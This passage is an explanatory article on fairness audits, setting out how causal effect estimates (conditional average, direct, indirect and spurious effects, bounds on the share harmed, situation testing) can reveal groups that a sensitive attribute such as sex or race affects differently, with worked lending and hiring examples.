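# Finding groups that a sensitive attribute affects differently: effect-based discovery in fairness audits

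## Fairness audits, fixed demographic groups and groups defined by effect

A fairness audit checks whether a decision procedure, such as a hiring test, a loan model or a hospital's risk score, treats some groups of people worse than others. The auditor sorts people by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that is a legally or morally suspect basis for unequal treatment, and compares a rate, such as the share of applicants approved, across the groups. These groups, such as women and men or Black and white applicants, are usually fixed before anyone looks at the data. In effect-based discovery, the auditor first estimates how much the decision would change for each person if the sensitive attribute were different, then groups people by the size and sign of those estimates.

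### Groups fixed in advance

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each category of applicant, meaning the share whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected category to get an impact ratio. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and the combinations of the two. The city's rule sets no minimum ratio, but US employment practice customarily uses the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

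Medical audits also often choose their groups beforehand. For example, *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, covers race, sex, age and 12 social determinants of health, plus three intersections of these.

Fixed demographic groups have several advantages. They are mostly the groups that the law names, anyone with the records can compute each group's rates without assumptions about the population, and nobody can pick the groups to suit a result. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the people it happened to misclassify, a group that can be defined only after looking at the errors.

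A rate for a large group is an average, so it can hide differences between the smaller groups within it. The city's rule illustrates its method with invented figures in which the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women. In the same example, it selects 52.0% of Asian men and 45.8% of Asian women, but 42.0% of Black men and 45.7% of Black women. The gap between the sexes runs in opposite directions in the two groups, and the overall rates barely show it.

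### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues constructed an extreme example of this. Their population is split evenly and independently by race (Black or white) and sex, and their classifier gives a positive decision to Black men and white women and to nobody else. The rate of positive decisions is 50% among men, women, Black people and white people, so comparing groups by race or sex alone shows no difference, even though every Black man gets a positive decision and no Black woman does. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts, but stress that it can arise without any intent.

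Their remedy is to require parity across a very large collection of groups built from combinations of sensitive attributes. They score the unfairness to a group by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its rate of positive decisions and the overall rate. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.125. The score for women as a whole is zero. Weighting by population share keeps tiny groups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the search. The search is computationally hard even with this weighting.

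*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) traces the problem to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically as Black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

A classifier can be fair on each attribute separately but unfair to finer groups, even when nobody designs it that way. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on four datasets while equalizing false positive rates (the share of actual negatives that a classifier wrongly labels positive) across one attribute at a time. On three of the four, these classifiers were much less fair to the finer groups than classifiers trained to account for those groups. On the fourth, a set of law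 school records, equalizing the rates across single attributes also equalized them across the finer groups. The datasets were small, from 396 to 2,053 records, and fairness was measured on the training records, so the sizes of the gaps are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Better evidence comes from tools in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. The pooled applications pass the four-fifths test, since the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers analysed positions separately, 17.6% of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to analyse showed adverse impact against them, and 10.6% still did after a correction for the number of tests. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool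 passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports Bana's example of a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs.

An auditor who wants to see past the average must choose how to divide the data into smaller groups. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) divided data from Barcelona's public employment agency by sector, salary band, contract type, education and age. Outcomes for women and men were statistically indistinguishable overall. In shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, however, women had an impact ratio of 0.786, and women aged 46 to 55 had one of 0.77. These divisions were sensible guesses, and some revealed disparities, but this approach is limited to groups the auditor thinks of. A search like that of Kearns and colleagues looks only at combinations of sensitive attributes. Either method could miss a group defined by something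 as ordinary as a gap in a CV.

The Barcelona data also lack information on candidates' qualifications, skills and work experience. A gap in shortlisting rates therefore does not by itself show an effect of sex, because it could reflect how the agency treats women or differences between the women and men who come up for a given vacancy.

### Two outcomes for each person

To say what an effect is, statisticians give each person two potential outcomes. Suppose the decision is whether to approve an application. For applicant *i*, let *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) be the decision if the application records a woman and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) the decision if it records a man, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The individual effect is the difference:

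$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

It equals −1 for someone who would lose approval by being recorded as a woman, +1 for someone who would gain it, and 0 for someone whose decision would stay the same. Ordinarily nobody can observe it, because each application goes in only once, under one sex. What an auditor can hope to estimate is the mean of these differences among people who share the same recorded characteristics *x*, such as education, experience and employment history. This is the conditional average effect, which the literature abbreviates to CATE:

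$$\tau(x) = E\,[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid X_i = x\,]$$

In a small example, 1,000 of 2,000 applicants have a career gap and 1,000 do not. Each half contains 500 women and 500 men, and the women and men in each half are otherwise alike.

| Applicants | Approved if recorded as a man | Approved if recorded as a woman | Conditional average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career gap | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
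| Without a career gap | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| All | 55% | 55% | 0 |

An auditor who compares women with men counts 250 + 300 = 550 approvals among 1,000 women and 300 + 250 = 550 among 1,000 men, so the impact ratio is 1. Yet recorded sex changes the approval rate by ten points for everyone in the pool. Even an auditor who looked at career gaps would find an impact ratio of 50/60, or 0.83, in the half where women are approved less often, which passes the four-fifths test.

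An effect-based audit would start from the estimated effects. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, they cluster around −10 points for one set of applicants and +10 for the other. The auditor separates the two clusters, looks for what distinguishes the people in them, and finds the career gap without needing to suspect it beforehand. Groups formed this way, by the size of people's estimated causal effects, are effect-defined groups. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) calls them "sub-groups" and keeps "sensitive category" for groups such as women or Asian applicants.

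Unlike an intersection such as "Black women", an effect-defined group normally contains people with different values of the sensitive attribute. The −10 group includes both men and women with a career gap. Being recorded as women would have hurt these men, so they benefit from being recorded as men.

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a conditional average also doesn't show what would happen to any one person. Among 100 applicants with a career gap, the fall from 60 approvals to 50 could mean that ten people lose approval and nobody gains it, or equally that 50 lose it and 40 others gain it. Both cases would produce the same table, and the same estimate from any data in which each person appears under only one sex.

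The career-gap figures are made up, but real employers show a similar pattern. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and randomly varied the signals of race and sex, so differences in response were effects of those signals. On average, employers contacted female and male applicants equally often. But some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, spread roughly evenly around zero. Identifying these firms was much harder. When the researchers held the false discovery rate (the expected share of flagged firms that are flagged wrongly) to 5%, they could identify one company that discriminated against men and none against women.

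A comparison of rates can mislead when effects cancel between groups, and also when other influences offset an attribute's direct effect. In mortgage records from Washington State, Kohankhaki and colleagues found that acceptance rates for Asian and other applicants differed by half a percentage point. They estimated that the direct effect of race, the part that does not pass through recorded characteristics such as income, favoured non-Asian applicants by 3 percentage points, but influences in the opposite direction nearly cancelled it. The 3-point estimate may be unreliable because the analysis did not include credit history.

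### Bad outcomes, frequent errors and strong effects

Several kinds of software search data for groups that fare badly, but they define these groups differently. Some find people with bad outcomes, whom the sensitive attribute may not affect. For example, if a job requires a licence, nearly all applicants without one will fail, but if they fail equally often whatever their sex, sex has no effect on their outcomes. Bi and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where patients at high risk are not necessarily those whom a treatment affects differently.

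Other tools look for people about whom a model is often wrong. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) searches for groups on which a model performs differently and splits the disparity into systematic bias and variance. Such searches require the right answer for each person, for instance whether a borrower repaid. An effect is defined by the two potential outcomes and requires no right answer, but estimating it from past records takes causal assumptions that counting errors does not. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) makes a related distinction between methods that search for high error rates, which compare a group with the whole population, and methods that compare the outcomes of two populations within the group.

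In the career-gap example, applicants with and without a gap both have an approval rate of 55%. A search for low approval rates would miss both groups, although the attribute affects every cell of the table. In practice, the two kinds of group may overlap. Kohankhaki and colleagues report that the groups they estimated to be most affected by race also had the largest classification errors. They found this in two datasets, and the definitions do not guarantee it in others.

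### Auditing records and auditing a model

The outcome *Y* can also come from two sources. It may be a past outcome in a dataset, such as who got the loan or who made the shortlist. The effect then reflects the entire process that produced the record. In Barcelona that process had seven stages. An analyst at the agency chose the search terms, a vendor's platform returned profiles using a matching method the agency could not inspect, and the analyst picked the shortlist by hand. A disparity in shortlisting could have entered at any of those points.

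*Y* may also be the output of a model, in which case the auditor studies only the model. This question is narrower but often easier to answer, because an auditor can rerun a model but not a hiring manager's past decision. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, generated the recommendation each applicant would have received from every pymetrics model, including models for jobs the person never applied to. However, the larger decision process that uses a model may fail an audit even if the model passes.

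Measuring a model person by person does not by itself avoid the averaging problem. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that computes, for each decision, how far characteristics standing in for sex or race shifted the score. On a standard set of US census records, the shift averaged +7.49 points for the favoured sex and −7.95 for the other, which matches the direction of the gap in selection rates. The paper treats such agreement as a test of the method. The sizes agree only loosely, since on criminal-justice data with a wider gap in rates the average shifts were only 0.00 and −1.21. The audit also averages by fixed group, so its averages for the career-gap pool would be zero.

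### The stages of an effect-based audit

An effect-based audit has five stages. First, the auditor defines the effect by specifying what would change if the attribute were different and whether to count influence that passes through other characteristics, such as occupation. Second, the auditor estimates that effect for each person, in practice by estimating the conditional average effect for people with the same recorded characteristics. Third, the auditor forms groups by cutting the estimates into bands or by looking for a rule, such as "has a career gap", that picks out people with similar estimates. Fourth, the auditor tests the groups, preferably on records not used to form them, because a group chosen for its large estimate will tend to look more extreme than it is. Finally, the auditor reports who is in each group, how many people it contains, the size and direction of the effect,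 and how uncertain these findings are.

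## Which effect of a sensitive attribute is measured

An effect-based audit starts by defining the effect, because sex or race can influence a decision in more than one way. A lender may treat an application differently because it lists the applicant as a woman. Her sex may also have affected her income, job or credit record, which the lender considers. The women and men who apply may also differ in ways that sex did not cause, such as age.

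### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Income, job and credit record are mediators here, meaning that the sensitive attribute influences them and they influence the outcome. Age is a confounder because it is associated with the attribute and influences the outcome, but the attribute does not cause it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, used this distinction to split an observed gap into three parts.

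Let *A* be the sensitive attribute, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let *M* be the mediators, which are income, job and credit record. As before, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are a person's outcomes as a woman and as a man. *M*(1) and *M*(0) are the mediators the person would have had as a woman and as a man. *Y*(1, *M*(0)) is the person's outcome if the lender sees her as a woman but she has the income, job and credit record she would have had as a man.

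The total effect includes everything that would change with the attribute, mediators included:

$$TE = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,]$$

The direct effect changes the attribute but leaves the mediators alone, and the indirect effect does the opposite:

$$DE_{0\to1}(a) = E[\,Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0) \mid A = a\,]$$

$$IE_{0\to1}(a) = E[\,Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0) \mid A = a\,]$$

The *a* in brackets shows whose effects go into the average, 0 for men and 1 for women. The spurious effect is a comparison between two sets of people under the same value of the attribute:

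$$SE_{0\to1} = E[\,Y(0) \mid A = 1\,] - E[\,Y(0) \mid A = 0\,]$$

The spurious effect is the gap that would remain between today's women and today's men if all of them had been men. "Spurious" means only that the attribute did not cause this part of the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of a company that hires only well-educated applicants, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company hires fewer believers, but changing an applicant's religion would not change their chance of being hired, so the whole gap is spurious. Zhang and Bareinboim call this "spurious discrimination", although education is a legitimate ground for hiring in their example.

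The three parts add up to the observed gap:

$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0] = DE_{0\to1}(0) - IE_{1\to0}(0) - SE_{1\to0}$$

The equation follows from turning the men's approval rate into the women's in three steps. First, the lender is told that the men are women, but nothing else about them changes, and the rate moves by the direct effect. Second, the men get the incomes, jobs and credit records they would have had as women. Third, they are replaced with the women who actually applied, which brings the rate to the women's approval rate. The last two effects have minus signs because their formulas run from 1 to 0, the reverse of these steps. The equation holds for any form of relationship between the variables. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) derived similar equations for averages over the whole population and over people who share the same confounders.

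### A lending example

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan. They are alike except that sex has affected their credit records, which are the only mediator.

| Credit record | Men | Men approved | Women | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500 | 80% | 800 | 70% |
| Missed payment | 500 | 40% | 200 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 60% |

The observed gap is zero, although the lender approves women less often than men with the same record. If the lender treated the 1,000 men as women, it would approve 70% of those with a clean record and 20% of the others, or 45% overall, so the direct effect is −15 percentage points. If the men also had the credit records they would have had as women, the rate would return to 60%, so the better records add 15 points. There are no confounders, so the spurious effect is zero.

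An auditor could also take these steps in the other order. Men with women's records would have an approval rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, which makes the indirect effect +12 points. Seeing them as women would then lower the rate by 12 points. Either order gives the correct total of zero, but adding the −15 from one to the +12 from the other does not. The two orders differ because a missed payment lowers women's approval rate by 50 points and men's by 40. Zhang and Bareinboim show that in a linear model, which has no such interactions, the three effects simply add up. In other models, an auditor who reports a direct effect should also report whose mediators it holds fixed.

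The cancellation can be far larger. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the observed gap was less than one percentage point even though the direct effect was −81 points.

Equal gaps can also have different causes. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two imaginary versions of a university whose admission rate is 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. In the first, the admissions process ignores sex, but more men than women apply to the departments that admit most of their applicants, so the gap is entirely indirect. In the second, the process favours men and ignores department, so the gap is entirely direct.

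Which of these effects counts as unfair is a legal and moral question. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using the attribute in the decision. They connect the other effects to disparate impact, which covers neutral rules with unequal results but makes an exception for business necessity. Judea Pearl, who developed the causal diagrams behind these definitions, had earlier similarly linked the direct effect of sex to what US employment law forbids. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, called Pearl's reading "at least incomplete", because the law also covers cases where sex was only one of several motivating factors.

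### How the choice of effect changes the groups

Income, job and credit history partly result from race or sex. An auditor who estimates conditional average effects using every column in the data compares women and men with the same income, job and credit history. Holding these mediators constant blocks any influence that passes through them, so the audit measures a direct effect, often without anyone having decided that it should. Kohankhaki and colleagues deliberately grouped people by direct effect, treating income as a mediator in their mortgage data. The career gap in the earlier hiring example is probably a mediator too, since sex influences who takes time out of work.

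To see how the choice matters, suppose the lending table describes the lender's northern region. In the south, the lender has another 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it approves them at the same rates as in the north for each combination of sex and credit record. But sex does not affect credit records there, and half the men and half the women have clean ones. Sex does not affect where people live either.

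| Effect measured | Group | Men approved | Women approved | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Clean record | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Direct | Missed payment | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Total | North | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Total | South | 60% | 45% | −15 points |

Audits of direct and total effects would correctly pick out different groups. An audit of direct effects would pick out applicants with a missed payment, wherever they live, and lead an investigator to how the lender judges missed payments. An audit of total effects would lead the investigator to the south, where women don't have better records to make up for that treatment.

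An audit of total effects can't simply group people by credit record as well, because the record itself would change with sex. For example, 500 of the 1,000 northern men have a missed payment. If all 1,000 had been women, only 200 would have had one, so at least 300 of these 500 would have had a clean record. If exactly 300 would have, the lender would have approved (300 × 70% + 200 × 20%) / 500 = 50% of the group, 10 points more than it does now. If all 500 would have, and 200 of the other men would have missed a payment instead, the approval rate would have been 70%, or 30 points more than now. The data can't show which value in this range is correct. The direct effect for the same men is −20 points, so whether being male appears to harm or help this group would depend on which effect is measured.

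Plečko and Bareinboim state as a theorem that effects among people with given mediator values generally cannot be computed from records without further assumptions. The claim holds for total and indirect effects but is too broad for direct ones. A man's actual credit record is the one he would have as a man, so his expected direct effect is the difference between the approval rates of women and men with that record, if the assumptions in the next part hold.

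An audit that measures total effects can miss a direct effect, however finely it divides people into groups. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, women perform better at work, which raises their pay, but an executive's bias lowers it by the same amount. The total effect of sex is zero for every employee, so the audit would find no affected group. Finer groups do help with a sign reversal, where the attribute harms one group and benefits another, as in the career-gap example.

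Which effects count as direct also depends on the auditor's data. If the northern lender's file contained no credit records, the auditor would count their influence as direct, and the estimate would be zero instead of −15.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

For the total effect among people with confounders *c*, such as age and region, the auditor compares outcomes between women and men who share them:

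$$\tau(c) = E[Y \mid A=1, c] - E[Y \mid A=0, c]$$

This equals the causal effect only if no unrecorded confounder remains once *c* is held fixed. An unrecorded mediator does not bias the comparison, because its influence is part of the total effect. The attribute must not affect the recorded confounders. The comparison also requires overlap, meaning that both women and men occur at every value of *c*.

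Zhang and Bareinboim's formula for the direct effect adds the mediators *m*:

$$DE_{0\to1}(a) = \sum_{c,m} \big(E[Y \mid A=1, m, c] - E[Y \mid A=0, m, c]\big)\, P(m \mid A=0, c)\, P(c \mid A=a)$$

The auditor compares women and men who have the same mediators and confounders, then averages the differences over the mediators that men have. In the northern region this is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−20) = −15 points. The formula requires two more assumptions, which the indirect effect also requires. No unrecorded variable may influence both the mediators and the outcome, and no unrecorded confounder may link the attribute to the mediators. Overlap also becomes harder to achieve, because each combination of income, job, credit record and age that occurs among men must also occur among women. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that how the mediators influence one another makes no difference to the population-wide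 effects or to those among people with given confounders, so the auditor does not have to know, for example, whether education affected income through occupation.

A hidden cause of both the mediator and the outcome can lead an auditor to find effects that don't exist. Suppose a different lender bases its decisions only on savings, which the auditor's data leave out, and not on sex or credit records. It approves 80% of applicants with savings and 40% of those without, and half of each sex has savings. Among men, 80% of those with savings have a clean credit record, but only 20% of those without do. Among women, 80% have a clean record with or without savings.

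| Credit record | Men approved | Women approved | Apparent direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72% | 60% | −12 points |
| Missed payment | 48% | 60% | +12 points |
| All | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A clean record is a sign of savings in a man but not in a woman, so men with clean records have more savings than women with clean records. Holding the record constant therefore creates a difference in savings between the sexes that does not exist overall. An effect-based audit that holds the record constant would report a sign reversal even though the lender never looks at sex. The total effect, estimated without holding the record constant, is correctly zero.

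The danger is smaller when the audited outcome is a model's output and the auditor has all of the model's inputs. Hidden factors can then affect the output only through inputs the auditor can hold fixed. In records of human decisions, the auditor rarely knows everything the decision-maker saw.

Even sorting variables into confounders and mediators can be contentious. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, but in a segregated city race may partly determine where people live, which would make zip code a mediator. *Causal Humility* (2026) used the Adult dataset of US census records to test how far conclusions depend on such choices. The diagram produced by PC, an algorithm that infers causal diagrams from data, had several paths from sex to salary. The diagram from another algorithm, GES, had a direct path from sex but none from race. No path from any sensitive attribute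 to salary was fully established in all three diagrams the paper considered. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compared two causal models of the same setting, one with a direct influence of gender on the outcome and one without. At one decision threshold, the counterfactual gender gap was −0.150 under the first model and +0.037 under the second.

When the assumptions are too weak to give a single number, an auditor can report a range, such as the 10 to 30 points for men with a missed payment. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding such ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects.

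### Whether race or sex can change alone

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to imagine a person with a different sex or race. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, considers the practical side of this problem solvable, because an experimenter can change the signs of race that others see. The comedian Eddie Murphy did this in a television sketch by going around New York in white make-up.

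Kohler-Hausmann's own objection rests on the constructivist view of race, which the article says most academics and judges profess to hold. On this view, slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to jobs and housing created the racial categories and still give them their meaning. An experimenter who changes only a name or a skin colour therefore changes a sign of race rather than race itself. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that a causal effect alone cannot establish discrimination, because to call an act discriminatory is partly to say why it is wrong.

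Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to causal diagrams, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants because more women applied to competitive departments. Within departments, the rates were roughly equal. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to department choice, which also affects admission. To separate direct from indirect effects, the analyst must assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a mechanism that could change without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society. If department choice is one of them, the analyst can't change sex while holding department choice fixed, because that would change only part of sex.

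This objection is strongest against *Y*(1, *M*(0)), the outcome for a woman with the mediators of a man. The direct effect that most effect-based audits measure depends on this outcome, so the objection is strongest against that effect too. If the objection holds, the formula would still produce a number, but the auditor could no longer call it the effect of sex.

### Studying the perceived attribute

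One reply is to study the effect of the attribute as decision-makers perceive it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) attributes this reply to Greiner and Rubin, who proposed in 2011 that racial discrimination occurs when the perception of race causes worse treatment. For example, the comparison could be between how a prosecutor would handle a file if they believed the arrested person was Black and how they would handle the same file if they believed the person was white. This doesn't require imagining how the person's life would have differed if they had been of another race. Income and criminal record were settled before the prosecutor opened the file, so holding them constant only means leaving the rest of the file unchanged.

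This approach works for experiments that change the name on a job application and for audits that change the recorded sex in a model's input. It can also work for an audit of past human decisions if the decision-makers knew the attribute and the auditor has everything else they saw. It does not work for indirect effects, such as the effect of race on an applicant's income, because these happened before anyone perceived anything in the file. It also does not work for a model that receives neither the attribute nor any sign of it, because there is no perception to vary.

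Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving race involves more than registering a label. They cite studies in which names associated with Black Americans triggered beliefs about social class and criminal record, and another in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person did it. They compare this to a society that believes in witches, where a woman waves a stick and mutters. Depending on her hat, onlookers see either a witch casting a spell or a lady talking to herself. It would be odd to say that onlookers saw the same act in both cases and that only the woman's status differed.

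A researcher who controls for criminal record must therefore either assume that perceiving race brings no beliefs about crime, which these studies contradict, or deliberately remove such beliefs. Researchers usually remove them because they think people with the same record deserve the same treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to such views or to testing for discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend what they hold equal.

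Their point is a smaller problem for effect-based discovery than for the search for one pure effect of race. If a reader takes a career gap as a lack of commitment on a woman's application but as bad luck on a man's, the effect of recorded sex will be larger among people with career gaps, which is the kind of difference an effect-based audit is meant to find. The experiment still shows that the decision would have changed with the name or the entry for sex, even if the auditor can't tell which of the reader's beliefs changed it.

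### Modelling what race consists of

Another reply is to break race into its parts, which Sen and Wasow (2016) compare to a bundle of sticks. As Mossé and colleagues describe this view, discrimination occurs if any of the parts causes worse treatment. An auditor can then ask what happens when an applicant's name, neighbourhood or school changes, one at a time. This reply works for audits that can vary or compare such features separately, but each result is about only one feature. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) adds that who counts as Black or white depends on actual or presumed descent, which can stay the same while neighbourhood or criminal record varies. To that extent, at least, the category can be separated from the features that usually accompany it.

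Mossé and colleagues think that Sen and Wasow's proposal does not fully answer the modularity objection, and suggest modelling race at two levels. In their example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. Both can be causes because being crimson is one way of being red. They similarly treat race as a summary of more detailed natural and social features. The analyst specifies which combinations of features correspond to each race, and a change of race is a change from a combination for one race to a combination for another. On this account, race can't change while all its constituent features stay the same, but this is no more troubling than the fact that an object can't stop being red and remain crimson.

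The summary works well only if the different ways of changing race have similar effects on the outcome. If a lender reacts strongly to an applicant's address but not to the name, "the effect of race" depends on which of them the analyst changes. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing the constituents involves moral judgement, and they see having to make that choice explicit as a benefit. Their approach suits an audit that changes several features together, such as name, school and address. It could also support an estimate of an indirect effect, if the auditor specifies which characteristics are part of race and which result from it, and has data that meet the assumptions above.

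Many effect-based audits use past records and hold every available characteristic constant. They don't say who perceived the attribute or what it consists of, so neither reply covers them as they stand. Their estimates still describe a difference in outcomes between, for example, women and men with the same recorded characteristics, and an auditor can group people by the size of that difference. To call the difference discrimination, the auditor also has to argue that people with the same recorded characteristics should be treated alike, even where sex or race helped determine those characteristics.

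## Estimating the effect for an individual

An auditor who has chosen an effect and accepts the assumptions behind it still cannot compute that effect for one person, because even in a perfect randomized experiment each application goes out under only one sex. The main exception is a model that the auditor can rerun with the attribute changed. For past human decisions, an auditor can only put limits on the number of people harmed or estimate the average effect among similar people.

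### How many people the attribute harms

In the hiring example, the employer would approve 60% of applicants with a career gap as men and 50% as women. Let *h* be the percentage who would get approval only as men, and *b* the percentage who would get it only as women. Everyone else gets the same decision either way, so the ten-point fall in the approval rate must equal the difference between the two:

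$$h - b = 60 - 50 = 10$$

Since *b* cannot be negative, *h* is at least 10. It is at most 50, because it includes only applicants from the 50% whom the employer would refuse as women. So between 10% and 50% of these applicants lose approval only because they are recorded as women, and between 0% and 40% gain it for the same reason. Recorded sex could therefore decide the outcome for anywhere from 10% to 90% of them.

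Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, extends these limits to a population with recorded characteristics *x*. Let μ(*x*, 0) and μ(*x*, 1) be the approval rates of people with those characteristics when recorded as men and as women. Then:

$$E[\max\{\mu(x,0)-\mu(x,1),\,0\}] \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; E[\min\{\mu(x,0),\,1-\mu(x,1)\}]$$

Kallus proves that these are the narrowest limits the data allow, assuming overlap and no hidden confounding. The limits are tighter when the characteristics predict the decision well. Suppose half the applicants with a career gap hold a professional certificate. The employer would approve all the certificate holders if they were men and 90% if they were women. It would approve 20% of the others if they were men and 10% if they were women. The overall approval rates are still 60% and 50%, but exactly 10% of the certificate holders are harmed, as are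 between 10% and 20% of the others. The range for all applicants with a career gap therefore shrinks from 10–50% to 10–15%.

The lower limit can reveal harm that an average hides. The average effect across the whole hiring pool is zero, so the overall rates are compatible with no harm to anyone. But applicants with career gaps make up half the pool and lose ten percentage points on average, so being recorded as a woman must harm at least 5% of the pool. Kallus found a real example in an experiment with unemployed people in France. Replacing private job counselling with public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. But when Kallus accounted for participants' characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error.

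An auditor can calculate a lower limit on the share of people harmed from any group by multiplying the group's share of the population by its average loss. A poorly chosen group makes the limit too low, but only sampling error can make it too high. The calculation doesn't identify the people harmed. Kallus suggests starting with people whose conditional average effect is negative, but some of them may be unaffected or benefit.

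### Situation testing

Courts deal with individual complaints, so researchers have also tried to assess one person's case. In the legal procedure called situation testing, matched testers who differ in the sensitive attribute apply for the same job or flat. Thanh and colleagues turned this into a method for searching past records in 2011. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe how it works, here for a woman whom a bank has refused a loan:

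1. The auditor defines a distance between applicants. For a number such as salary, it is the difference between the two values divided by the range of the column. For a category such as occupation, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The auditor averages these distances over all the columns except sex.
2. The auditor finds the *k* women and the *k* men closest to the complainant. Legal situation tests often use 30.
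3. The auditor subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's.
4. The auditor flags the case if the difference exceeds a threshold, often zero, and checks whether chance could explain it.

For the last check, Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate a one-sided 95% confidence limit. If *p*<sub>w</sub> and *p*<sub>m</sub> are the refusal rates of the women and the men, the limit is:

$$(p_w - p_m) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w)+p_m(1-p_m)}{k}}$$

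Suppose the bank refused 9 of the 15 nearest women and 2 of the 15 nearest men. The difference is 47 points and its lower confidence limit is 21 points, so the case counts as statistically significant. The formula is unreliable in small groups. If the bank refused every neighbouring woman and no neighbouring man, the formula would give a margin of error of zero, as it did for one complainant in Alvarez and Ruggieri's results.

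The difference in refusal rates estimates a conditional average effect for people like the complainant. If the columns include mediators such as salary, this effect is a direct effect. A small *k* makes the estimate noisy, while a large *k* brings in people who are less like her. When *k* is large enough to include everyone, the method compares all women with all men.

Imperfect matches can also make an effect appear where none exists. Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated 5,000 applicants to a bank that ignores sex and approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. A woman and a man with identical finances always get the same decision, so the direct effect of sex is zero for everyone. With *k* = 15, situation testing still flagged 55 of the 1,712 women. In these cases, the neighbouring women averaged about $224,800 by the bank's formula and the neighbouring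 men about $227,900, so the averages were close but fell on opposite sides of the cutoff. An auditor can reduce this problem by setting a maximum distance for neighbours, but some complainants will then have too few of them.

### Comparing the complainant with a modelled counterfactual

Alvarez and Ruggieri object to situation testing for a different reason. If a woman's salary is lower because of her sex, comparing her with men on the same salary ignores part of the effect of sex. In their counterfactual version, the auditor still compares her with similar women, but chooses men who resemble her as she would have been if she were a man.

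To describe the complainant as a man, the auditor needs equations for how sex affects her other characteristics. The auditor first works out what the equations leave unexplained about her, such as how far her salary is above or below the predicted salary. The auditor then changes her sex in the equations and recalculates her characteristics, keeping the unexplained part the same. In the simulation, being a woman lowers an applicant's salary by $15,000 on average and reduces her account balance. A woman earning $35,000 becomes a man earning $50,796 with a balance of $13,852. The auditor finds the *k* men closest to him and compares their refusal rate with that of the *k* women closest to her.

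This woman would probably lose her case. In this simulation, she has less money because of her sex, but the bank would have refused her the loan even if she were a man. Her male counterfactual scores $50,796 + 5 × $13,852 = $120,056 on the bank's scale, far below the cutoff, and the bank would also refuse the men most similar to him.

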